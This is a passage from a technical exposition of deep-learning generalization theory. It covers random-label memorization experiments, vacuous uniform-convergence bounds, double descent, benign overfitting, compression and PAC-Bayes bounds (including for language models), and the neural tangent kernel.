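Those figures come from training without regularizers, which are additions to the training procedure that discourage complicated solutions. The networks still did far better than chance on test images, although the traditional view was that a network with more weights than examples needs regularizers to generalize. Zhang and colleagues tested three: weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the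 training images. The gains were large enough to matter in practice. All three together raised Inception V3's test accuracy on ImageNet from 59.80% to 77.84%, and data augmentation alone raised it to 72.95%. On CIFAR-10, weight decay and random cropping raised the small Inception's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

Regularizers also did not reliably prevent memorization. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels, but AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when weight decay was used. Architecture affected test accuracy more than regularization did on CIFAR-10, where the small Inception beat the multilayer perceptrons by more than 30 points. Both kinds of network can memorize the training set, so that ability cannot explain the difference.

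Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for any labeling, a network much smaller than these has weights that fit it. A single hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights are enough to give *n* different inputs, each a list of *d* numbers, any outputs. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, chosen so that no two land on the same point, and numbers them in order. Hidden unit *j* outputs zero up to a threshold just below input *j*, and its output rises from there. Input 1 activates only unit 1, so that unit's output weight can set the answer for input 1. Input 2 activates units 1 and 2, and unit 2's output weight can correct for whatever unit 1 contributes. The same step works for each later input without changing the answers for earlier ones. For CIFAR-10 this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. The theorem proves only that such weights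 exist, while the experiment shows that gradient descent finds weights that memorize.

### Why the classical bounds are vacuous

The inference from the experiment to the bounds has four steps.

1. The small Inception fitted a random labeling of CIFAR-10 perfectly. If its class could fit only one labeling in a thousand, a random draw would have hit one of those with a chance of one in a thousand. The class can therefore almost certainly fit a large share of all labelings.
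2. Rademacher complexity averages the best fit over random labelings, and the best function in the class fits at least as well as the one that gradient descent found. The complexity should therefore be close to its maximum of 1. (The definition is for two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, but Zhang and colleagues expect the same result on related problems with two.)
3. A bound that adds this complexity to the training error is vacuous.
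4. The complexity depends on the class and the images but not on the labels. The bound is therefore just as vacuous for the true labels, although the network that learned from them is right on 85.75% of the test images.

The functions that gradient descent can find do not form a simple class, even if the full class includes many functions it would never find. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, if the reachable functions formed a simple class, training error would be close to true error for every source of data, including one that labels photographs at random. The true error for that source is 90%, so the training error would also have to be near 90%. In this experiment, gradient descent reached a training error of zero.

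The same reasoning applies to any guarantee that depends only on the architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples, because it is identical for true and random labels. Random labels produce a gap of 90 points between training and test error, so the guaranteed limit on the gap cannot be lower than that, even though the small Inception has a gap of only 14 points on true labels. Guarantees based on uniform stability, the most that replacing one training example can change the loss, fail for the same reason.

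This result is consistent with the theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which identifies the classes of functions that are guaranteed to generalize for every source of data. A class without that guarantee can still generalize on particular sources. The experiment refutes only the explanation that networks generalize because their class of functions is small.

Bounds that depend on the labels or on the learned function are still possible, and the perceptron has one. With more inputs than examples, the perceptron can usually fit random labels too, but its bound depends on the margin, which tends to be small for random labels and can be wide for true ones. The bound with shares *P*(*h*) also treats each function separately, so it can be strong for a function learned from true labels and vacuous for one learned from random labels. Bounds based on compressing a trained network use this. However,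 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* that the perceptron results explain some overparameterized linear models but not the power of nonlinear ones.

Even for linear models, it is difficult to find a property of the learned function that explains how well it classifies new examples. If a linear model starts with all weights at zero and has enough of them to fit the data, stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss tends toward the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Zhang and colleagues computed this solution directly for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a kernel function, and the test error was 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelet filters halved the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390, so a smaller norm doesn't explain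 why the second classifier does better.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object more broadly to explanations based on the simplicity of the learned function. The classical theory proves that a simple class of functions generalizes, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of individual functions. The length of a function's description also depends on the language chosen, so the same function can have a long description in one language and a short one in another. The bound with shares *P*(*h*) does not remove this difficulty, because it gives no reason to expect any particular choice of shares to favor the functions that networks learn from real data.

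### How networks fit real labels

The random-label experiment shows that networks can memorize, but not whether they do so on real data. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) compared training on real data with training on random labels and on noise images, using multilayer perceptrons on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

In one test, they trained a multilayer perceptron 100 times, each time from a different starting point and for a single pass through the data. On real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. On noise images, how often it got each example right varied no more than chance would produce. Isola's filing cabinet would store every example equally easily, so this result suggests that networks use patterns that many real examples share. Training time supports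 the same reading, because adding examples lengthened training much more when the data contained noise than when the data were real. Presumably, a new real example partly repeats what the network has already learned.

Arpit and colleagues then replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out examples peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, and fell as it fitted the random labels. They also estimated how complicated the learned function was by measuring the share of held-out images whose answer changed when the pixels were altered very slightly. That share rose sharply while the network was fitting the random labels. The networks therefore learned the common patterns before they memorized the exceptions.

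Arpit and colleagues found that dropout slowed the memorization of random labels while barely affecting accuracy on real ones. This qualifies the finding of Zhang and colleagues that regularizers cannot prevent memorization, since a regularizer may still delay it. Arpit and colleagues concluded that any useful measure of a network's capacity has to take the data into account.

Their experiments describe the order in which networks learn but do not explain it, as *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out. They also don't separate the effect of gradient descent from that of the architecture. Experiments with randomly guessed weights try to do this. Learning and memorizing also overlap. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on photographs with random labels still pick up properties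 of the photographs, which sometimes helped and sometimes hurt when the networks later trained on new images.

### A class with only good functions

After 2016, many theorists looked for smaller classes that reflect what gradient descent does, such as networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the resulting bounds can get worse with more training data. They trained five-layer networks on varying numbers of MNIST digits, using one example per step. The test error fell in proportion to *n*<sup>−0.43</sup>, where *n* is the number of training examples, but the weights moved farther from their starting values as *n* grew, and the bounds rose at least as fast as *n*<sup>0.68</sup>. At these rates, doubling the number of examples cuts the error by about 26%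 and raises the bounds by about 60%. The problem was less severe when each step used more examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter asked whether a better bound of this type could succeed. They considered the smallest class that could be useful, which contains only the functions that training returns on typical samples from one source. They constructed a source for which uniform convergence fails even on this class.

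Each input in their example has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2*yu*, where *y* is the label and *u* is a fixed list of numbers with length 1/√*n*. The noise part consists of *D* random numbers, drawn from a bell curve around zero with variance 32/*D*, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and adds *yx* for each of the *n* examples, whether or not its answer was right. Its signal weights end up as 2*nu*, and its noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise parts, each multiplied by its label. An answer is right when *y* times the score is positive, and this product takes three typical values:

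- **A new input:** the signal contributes 4. The noise contributes a random amount of typical size 32√(*n*/*D*), which is negligible if *D* is large enough. The answer is right.
- **A training input:** the noise weights contain this input's own noise, which adds about 32. The total is about 36, and the answer is right.
- **A training input with its noise reversed in sign:** the total is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the answer is wrong.

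So the classifier is almost perfect on fresh data, but it gets every example wrong in the sample *S*′ made by reversing all the noise in its training sample *S*. Because the bell curve is symmetric, *S*′ is as probable as *S*. A uniform bound may exclude samples with total probability δ, which the theorem takes to be at most 1/4. At most a quarter of the samples *S* are then excluded and at most another quarter lose their partner *S*′, so both remain with probability at least one half. For a typical remaining pair, the function learned from *S* has a true error of at most a tiny ε but an error of 100% on *S*′. The uniform bound must cover this gap, so it is at least 1 − ε, even if the class contains only functions with a true error this small.

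Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a nonlinear network. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as the number of training examples rose from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when they moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point. The learned boundary was in the right place almost everywhere but bent around the training points. Based on constructed tasks rather than photographs, they conjecture that large networks in general learn boundaries that are simple overall but complicated in tiny regions.

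Nagarajan and Kolter note that their result does not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay or another explicit regularizer. They also note that it concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can be from true error in either direction. In the example, the function's error on *S*′ is far above its true error, whereas a guarantee only needs to exclude true errors far above the training error. Nearly all existing techniques give two-sided bounds, and Nagarajan and Kolter saw no easy way to make them one-sided.

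Later work avoided this problem for some linear models. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) considers bounds that cover only the functions with zero training error on the given sample. For those functions, one-sided and two-sided bounds coincide. The counterexample also no longer applies, because the function learned from *S* gets everything wrong on *S*′ and so is excluded from the class when *S*′ is the sample. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) then proved that bounds of this kind explain why linear regression can predict well after fitting noisy data exactly, if the inputs follow a bell curve.

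Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, instead replace the learned function with a surrogate that behaves similarly but ignores some details of the training sample. The gap between the learned function's true and training errors equals the surrogate's gap plus the difference between the two functions' true errors and the difference between their training errors. Uniform convergence remains useful as one part of a proof because it can limit the surrogate's gap, but other arguments have to limit the differences, including by showing that ignoring those details does little harm on new inputs. In an example modeled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information about the training data was enough to make uniform convergence work.

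## Models with more parameters than examples: double descent and bounds from compression

When a model has more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data, and the test error depends on which setting training picks. Linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, is the easiest case to study because a formula gives the weights that gradient descent reaches. (Statisticians call weights parameters.)

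### Gradient descent picks the shortest solution

In linear regression, the prediction for input *x* is *w*·*x*, and training lowers the squared loss (*w*·*x* − *y*)², summed over the examples. Suppose the only training example is *x* = (1, 2) with *y* = 5. Any weights with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5 fit it exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). But these weights can give different predictions for other inputs. For the input (2, 1), they predict 10, 7, 4 and 1.

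The gradient of the loss is 2(*w*·*x* − *y*)*x*, which is a multiple of *x*. If the weights start at zero, they therefore stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and the only point on that line that fits the example is (1, 2). This is also the shortest solution, because every other solution equals (1, 2) plus a vector perpendicular to *x*, which makes it longer by Pythagoras's theorem.

The same argument works for *n* examples, because each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights. If *X* is the table with one training input per row, and the rows are independent of each other, gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution

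$$\hat{w} = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

This is an implicit bias, like the tendency toward wide margins under the logistic loss, but here the solution depends on where training starts. In the example, training that starts at (2, −1) ends at (3, 1).

### Why test error peaks and then falls

Statistics textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped curve. As a model gains weights, its test error first falls because the model can express more of the pattern, then rises because it also fits the noise in the labels. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues argued in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) that the U is only part of a longer curve, which they called double descent. Once a model is large enough to fit every training example, making it larger can reduce test error again. Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), traces this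 observation to at least a 1989 paper by Manfred Opper and colleagues.

A small example shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the true rule is *y* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ and the training inputs are (1, 2) and (1, 2.1). The correct labels are 5 and 5.2, but a measurement error makes the second one 5.3. With two weights and two examples, only the weights (−1, 3) fit the data exactly. They give 1 for the input (2, 1), but the correct label is 4. The training inputs are nearly parallel, so fitting a small change in one label requires a large change in the weights.

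If each input also has a third entry unrelated to the label, 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, many solutions fit, and the shortest is about (0.99, 2.03, −0.05). Its prediction for (2, 1) is within 0.06 of the right answer, whether the third entry is 1 or −1. The extra weight helps because the third entry differs between the two examples, so even a small weight can absorb the measurement error.

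For random inputs, the average effect has a simple formula. Let every entry of every input be an independent draw from a standard bell curve, and let the labels follow a linear rule plus noise of variance σ². If the model has *d* weights and *n* training examples, the noise in the training labels adds on average

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\ \text{ if } d<n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1}\ \text{ if } d>n+1$$

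to the expected squared error on new inputs. Between these two ranges the average is infinite. With more weights than examples there is a second cost. The shortest solution captures only the part of the true weights that lies along the training inputs, so it misses on average a share 1 − *n*/*d* of the signal. For 100 examples:

| Weights | Error added by noise, in units of σ² | Share of signal missed |
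|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0% |
| 90 | 10 | 0% |
| 98 | 98 | 0% |
| 102 | 100 | 2% |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

The damage from noise peaks when the numbers of weights and examples are about equal, then nearly disappears as the number of weights grows. The last column shows why this does not make large models good in general. When all input directions are equally strong, the model with 1,000 weights is little affected by noise mainly because it learns very little.

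The peak also moves with the number of examples. With 110 weights, going from 50 to 100 examples raises the error due to noise from 0.85σ² to 11.1σ². Preetum Nakkiran studied this effect in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), and with colleagues he found it in deep networks too. They proposed that the peak occurs where a network's "effective model complexity", roughly the largest number of examples the training procedure can fit, matches the size of the training set. Longer training raises that number, so a peak can also appear during training.

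Deep networks show double descent most clearly when some labels are wrong. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it with a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes, with 15% of the labels deliberately falsified. Stopping training early weakens the effect. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests early stopping as one reason. So the peak in test error gives evidence about how overparameterized models work, but someone training a large network may never see it.

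Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested whether the peak is a property of individual networks or of model size. They trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomized, and the test loss of individual networks peaked as expected. They then added random noise to each training step, so that the weights kept moving among values that fit reasonably well and were not too large. When they averaged the predicted probabilities over eight such runs, there was no pronounced peak.

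With fully random labels, the best possible loss is ln 10, or about 2.303, which a uniform guess achieves. Near the peak, individual networks had an average loss of 8.659, so they were often confidently wrong, while the averaged prediction had a loss of 2.303. This agrees with the small example, where noise forced a single solution to extreme weights. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the noisy procedure also favors small weights. Averaging ordinarily trained networks partly separates the two effects. With 20% random labels, averaging 32 or more networks removed a rise in error between two widths near the peak. With fully random labels, averaging 16 networks did not remove the corresponding rise in loss.

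### When fitting noise does little harm

Overfitting is benign if a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as the best possible model. Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm solution, in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019). The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be their variances along perpendicular directions, from the strongest direction to the weakest, and define two "effective ranks":

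$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Both ranks count the directions that remain after the *k* strongest, giving less weight to weaker directions. If *m* equally strong directions remain, both ranks equal *m*. Let *k*\* be the smallest *k* for which *r*ₖ exceeds a fixed multiple of *n*. Overfitting is benign if *r*₀ and *k*\* are small compared with *n* while *R* at *k*\* is large compared with *n*. The error from noise is then at most a constant times σ²(*k*\*/*n* + *n*/*R*), with *R* taken at *k*\*.

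In other words, the inputs need a few strong directions that carry the signal and very many weak ones. With 100 examples, one direction of variance 1, and 100,000 directions of variance 0.00001 each, *r*₀ is 2, *k*\* is 1 and *R*₁ is 100,000, so the expression in brackets is 1/100 + 100/100,000 = 0.011. The model fits every noisy label exactly, yet the noise adds only about 1% of its own variance to the test error. The model also keeps nearly all of the signal, because the weight on the strong direction shrinks by only about 1%.

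The weak directions make this possible. Each example has 100,000 weak entries, and the vectors they form for any two examples are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore fit the error in one label by adjusting its weights along that example's vector, with little effect on its other predictions. Predictions for new inputs also change little, because their weak entries form vectors almost perpendicular to those of the training examples. The inputs in the table above fail the conditions because all their directions are equally strong, so *r*₀ equals *d* and cannot be small compared with *n* when there are more weights than examples.

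These conditions are demanding. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the inputs have infinitely many directions and their distribution stays fixed as the number of examples grows, the variances must fall off very slowly. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) adds that the outcome can depend on how length is measured and on whether the inputs follow a bell curve. A result for one linear model therefore may not hold for another, let alone for a deep network.

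Networks in practice often fall between the extremes. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) calls overfitting "tempered" if fitting noise does lasting but limited harm. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is a simple case. If 10% of the training labels are flipped at random between two classes, then with enough data the classifier is wrong on about 10% of new inputs, because the example it copies has a wrong label that often. Benign overfitting would bring this error to zero, and catastrophic overfitting would make the classifier useless. The paper reports tempered overfitting in experiments with both deep networks and kernel methods. The results of Zhang and colleagues also fit this description, since test error rose steadily as they randomized more labels.

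### A guarantee from a short description

The linear results give test errors for particular kinds of input. To get a guarantee for a trained network without knowing how its inputs vary, one can measure how short a description of it can be. There are few short descriptions, so a classifier that has one is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck.

Before seeing the data, we choose a code that gives every classifier *h* a string of *C*(*h*) bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin until the tosses spell one of the strings, the chance that they spell the string for *h* is 2<sup>−*C*(*h*)</sup>. The tosses can spell only one string, so these chances add up to at most 1. The bound follows in three steps.

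1. For one classifier chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by *t* or more. The limit is *e*<sup>−2*nt*²</sup>.
2. Give each classifier its own margin *t*(*h*), just wide enough to make that limit equal to δ · 2<sup>−*C*(*h*)</sup>.
3. Add up these limits over all classifiers. The total chance that *any* classifier exceeds its margin is at most δ, so the bound also holds for the one that training selects.

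Solving step 2 for *t* gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the bound with shares *P*(*h*) from the first section, with each share set to 2<sup>−*C*(*h*)</sup>.

A network with 1.2 million weights, stored at 32 bits each, has a description of 38.4 million bits. With *n* = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root in the bound is then about 16, or 1,600 percentage points. A description of 5,000 bits adds only about 19 points. The square root stays below 1 up to roughly 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes), or about an eighth of a bit per weight. The bound is therefore useful only if the trained network can be described in far fewer bits than its file uses.

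A description of a network that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes also describes the labels, so it must be at least 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits, long on average. The bound then adds more than 100 percentage points to the training error and so guarantees nothing, which is correct for a network that has learned nothing. For true labels, the description can be much shorter.

The code must not depend on the training data. Otherwise, one could train a network, assign it the string "0", and claim that its description is one bit long. Ordinary file formats cause a smaller problem, because one file can be the beginning of another. Wilson corrects for this by adding 2 ln *C* to *C* ln 2, which raises the bound for 5,000 bits by about 0.05 points.

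### PAC-Bayes bounds

A description wastes bits if it specifies the weights more precisely than the network needs. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the waste by describing a whole distribution of weights instead of a single list. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Choose a distribution *P* over weights before seeing the data, called the prior, and a distribution *Q* after training. One version of the bound, due to David McAllester, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every *Q* at once:

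$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{true error}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{training error}] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_Q$ averages over networks drawn from *Q*, and KL(*Q*‖*P*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(*Q*/*P*) over the same draws. It measures how much *Q* narrows the choice of networks compared with *P*. Suppose *P* spreads a weight evenly between −1 and 1, and *Q* spreads it evenly over the interval in which the network works. If that interval has width 0.02, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. If it has width 0.5, the divergence is ln 4, or about 1.4. A network that still works after large changes to its weights therefore gets a better bound. If *Q* puts all its probability on one classifier *h*, the divergence is ln(1/*P*(*h*)), which gives nearly the same result as the compression bound.

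Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to compute what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. They trained multilayer perceptrons on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then placed a bell curve around each trained weight and used gradient descent again, adjusting the centers and widths of the curves to lower the bound. They centered the prior on the random weights from which training had started. Their bounds use a sharper inequality than the one above and hold with probability 96.5%.

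| Hidden layers | Weights | KL divergence | Test error, trained network | Test error, randomized network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous |

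The divergence for the smallest network is about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 63 weights. Making the network five times larger raised the bound by only about six percentage points, while training on random labels made it vacuous. But the bounds are about five times the error on held-out digits. They also apply to a randomized network, which draws fresh weights from *Q* every time it classifies an image, not to the network people would use.

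### Larger networks and language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a network of practical size by compressing the network with standard engineering tools. The bound on the error rate was 96.5% on ImageNet, where guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. The paper estimates that compressing the network to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size it achieved, would have given a sharp bound.

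Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further by changing how they train them. They write the *D* weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw,$$

where θ₀ is the random starting point, *P* is now a fixed random matrix, and *w* has only *d* entries, far fewer than *D*. Training adjusts only *w*. It also rounds each entry to one of a few levels, which are learned too, and a variable-length code gives common levels shorter strings. The random parts cost nothing because they don't depend on the data. With 2,000 entries and four equally common levels, for example, the entries take 4,000 bits and the list of levels and their frequencies about 110 more. For 50,000 examples, that adds roughly 17 points to the training error.

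The table compares the bounds, in percent, with the error rate of guessing.

| Data set | Guessing | 2018 method | 2022 method | 2022 method, prior fitted to part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 90 | 46 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 90 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 100 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

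The bounds in the last column are much tighter but explain less, because their prior comes from training on some of the examples and the bound then uses only the rest. Lotfi and colleagues found that they could skip the PAC-Bayes step, apply Hoeffding's inequality to the prior network on the remaining examples, and get results as good as or better than earlier bounds of this kind. Because this procedure is close to an ordinary held-out test, they argue that only bounds whose prior does not depend on the data help to explain generalization. Wilson cites the 16.6% figure for CIFAR-10 as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight, but the figure relevant to his argument is 58.2%.

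With data-independent priors, the bounds get worse when someone shuffles the images' pixels and improve for networks whose architecture suits rotated images, as they should. However, *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) reports that errors introduced by rounding the weights make up much of the bound, even though the original network fits its training data almost perfectly. It also reports that the divergence hardly changes as the training set grows, so the complexity term does not reflect what the network gains from more data. Wilson's answer to the first kind of objection is that networks trained in such a small space often perform nearly as well as the originals.

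Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and their loss −ln *p* has no upper limit. Hoeffding's inequality requires one, so the method needs some changes. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, mix each prediction with a small share of uniform guessing. With 50,000 possible tokens and a 10% share, for instance, the loss cannot exceed ln 500,000, or about 13.1. They obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion weights, and found that larger models were more compressible and had better bounds.

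*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) describes two weaknesses in those bounds. The compressed models generated poor text, and *n* was the number of documents, because tokens within a document are not independent. The newer method compares each token's loss with its expected value given the preceding text. These differences average out over a long text even though the tokens depend on each other, so *n* becomes the number of tokens. If each document has 1,000 tokens, the same description then adds about a thirtieth as much to the bound. The method can therefore allow longer descriptions, and it gives non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights and is used in practice. However, the guarantee covers only newly drawn next tokens in the contexts of the training text, not whole new documents.

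Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, ask why larger language models generalize better. Engineers who want the most from a computing budget increase weights and tokens together. If each weight takes the same number of bits, *C*/*n* then stays constant, and the simple bound predicts no improvement. But as the models grow, their loss varies less from token to token, and rounding their weights does less damage. A bound that includes both effects shrinks predictably with size. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to language models further trained on tasks with checkable answers, and needs to describe only the change this training makes to the weights.

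### Do these results explain generalization?

Wilson thinks that existing theory can explain how overparameterized networks generalize, and that other models behave the same way. His explanation relies on a soft inductive bias, which favors some solutions without ruling any out. His main example is a polynomial with terms up to *x*¹⁵⁰ and a penalty on each squared coefficient that doubles with every power of *x*. The polynomial can fit pure noise exactly, like the networks that memorized random labels. But when the data follow a simple curve, the fitted polynomial consists mostly of low powers and predicts well. Benign overfitting therefore also occurs in models far simpler than networks, and PAC-Bayes and compression bounds describe both.

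He explains double descent in a similar way. Once several solutions fit the training data perfectly, they all have the same training loss. As the network grows, "flat" solutions, whose weights can change without raising the loss much, take up more of the available volume and become easier to find. He measures flatness by effective dimensionality, the sum of λ/(λ + α) over the curvatures λ of the loss in different directions, where α is a constant. With α = 1 and curvatures of 100, 100 and 0.01, this is about 2, which means the data strongly constrain the weights in two of the three directions. In a ResNet-18 trained on photographs in 100 classes, effective dimensionality rose with the network's size until the network could fit the training data, then fell along with the test loss.

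Wilson's argument refutes the claim that no existing theory can distinguish learning from memorizing. Zhang and colleagues asked for a measure that differs between true and random labels, and Dziugaite and Roy's bound is such a measure.

The bounds explain much less about why learning happens. To compute one, an engineer trains the network, measures its training error, and compresses it into as small a file as possible. The proof doesn't depend on how the network was found, so the bound holds for any training method but can't explain why a particular method works. It shows that a compressible network that fits the data will generalize, but not why training on photographs produces a compressible network. For the polynomial, the reason is plain, because a person wrote the penalty into the loss. Nobody wrote such a penalty for a neural network, and so far nobody has derived one from the architecture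 and the training rule. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions. Dziugaite and Roy also leave open whether stochastic gradient descent must lead to the kind of solution for which their bound is low.

The choice of code is another difficulty, which Sterkenburg and colleagues raised for simplicity in general. Wilson replies that changing the programming language changes the length of a description by no more than the length of a translation program, typically a few kilobytes or less. That is negligible next to terabytes of text. But one kilobyte is 8,192 bits, and for 50,000 photographs it would by itself add 24 points to the bound, more than the 5,000-bit network did in the earlier example.

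Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, try to get the description length from the training process. They split the training set into blocks and encode the labels of each block with a network trained on the blocks before it. If a sender and a receiver shared the inputs and the training procedure, the sender could transmit all the labels this way, and the receiver could then train the same final network without being sent any weights. The regret is the total length of the encoded labels minus the length the final network would need to encode them. Yang and colleagues prove that when the final network fits the data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on a suitably defined description length of its weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

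The correlation is partly expected, because each block is new data for the network that encodes it. Low regret therefore means that the earlier networks generalized well to later labels. The result connects a short description to fast learning, but it does not explain why gradient descent learns real tasks from so few examples.

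## Infinitely wide networks and the proposal for a mechanics of learning

A theory that explains why gradient descent learns real tasks has to derive which solutions gradient descent tends to find from the architecture and the training rule. Mathematicians can do this for one idealized kind of network, in which every hidden layer has infinitely many units. With the usual random starting weights, training such a network amounts to linear regression, so the mathematics of minimum-norm solutions applies.

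### A network that is linear in its weights

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a network's output for input $x$ when its weights are $\theta$. As long as the weights stay near their starting values $\theta_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion comes close to the true output:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ contains the rate at which the output for $x$ changes with each weight. It can depend on $x$ in a complicated way, but it stays the same during training. The linearized network is therefore a linear regression that uses this gradient in place of the input. In the oatmeal problem, the regression would use 21 numbers for each bowl instead of three features.

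Suppose training lowers ½(*f* − *y*)², averaged over *n* examples. Each step moves the weights along a combination of the training inputs' gradients, so a step of length $\eta$ changes the output for any input $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

The function *K* is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how strongly training on one input changes the output for another. If the network starts with an output of zero everywhere, gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm solution, which predicts

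$$\hat f(x) = k(x)^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1} y,$$

where $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, and $\mathbf{K}$ is the table of kernel values among the training inputs. In plain linear regression the kernel is just *x*·*x*′. The earlier example had one training input, (1, 2), with label 5. The kernel is 4 between (2, 1) and (1, 2) and 5 between (1, 2) and itself, so the prediction for (2, 1) is 4 × 5/5 = 4, as before.

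For a real network, the formula for Δ*f* holds only for the next small step, because the gradients change as the weights do. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this complication disappears at infinite width. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with a smooth response, whose starting weights are independent draws from a bell curve and whose units divide their weighted sum by the square root of the number of terms. As the hidden layers grow, the kernel approaches a limit that depends only on the depth, the response and the variance of the starting weights, so in the limit two random starts give the same kernel. The kernel also stays at that limit throughout training.

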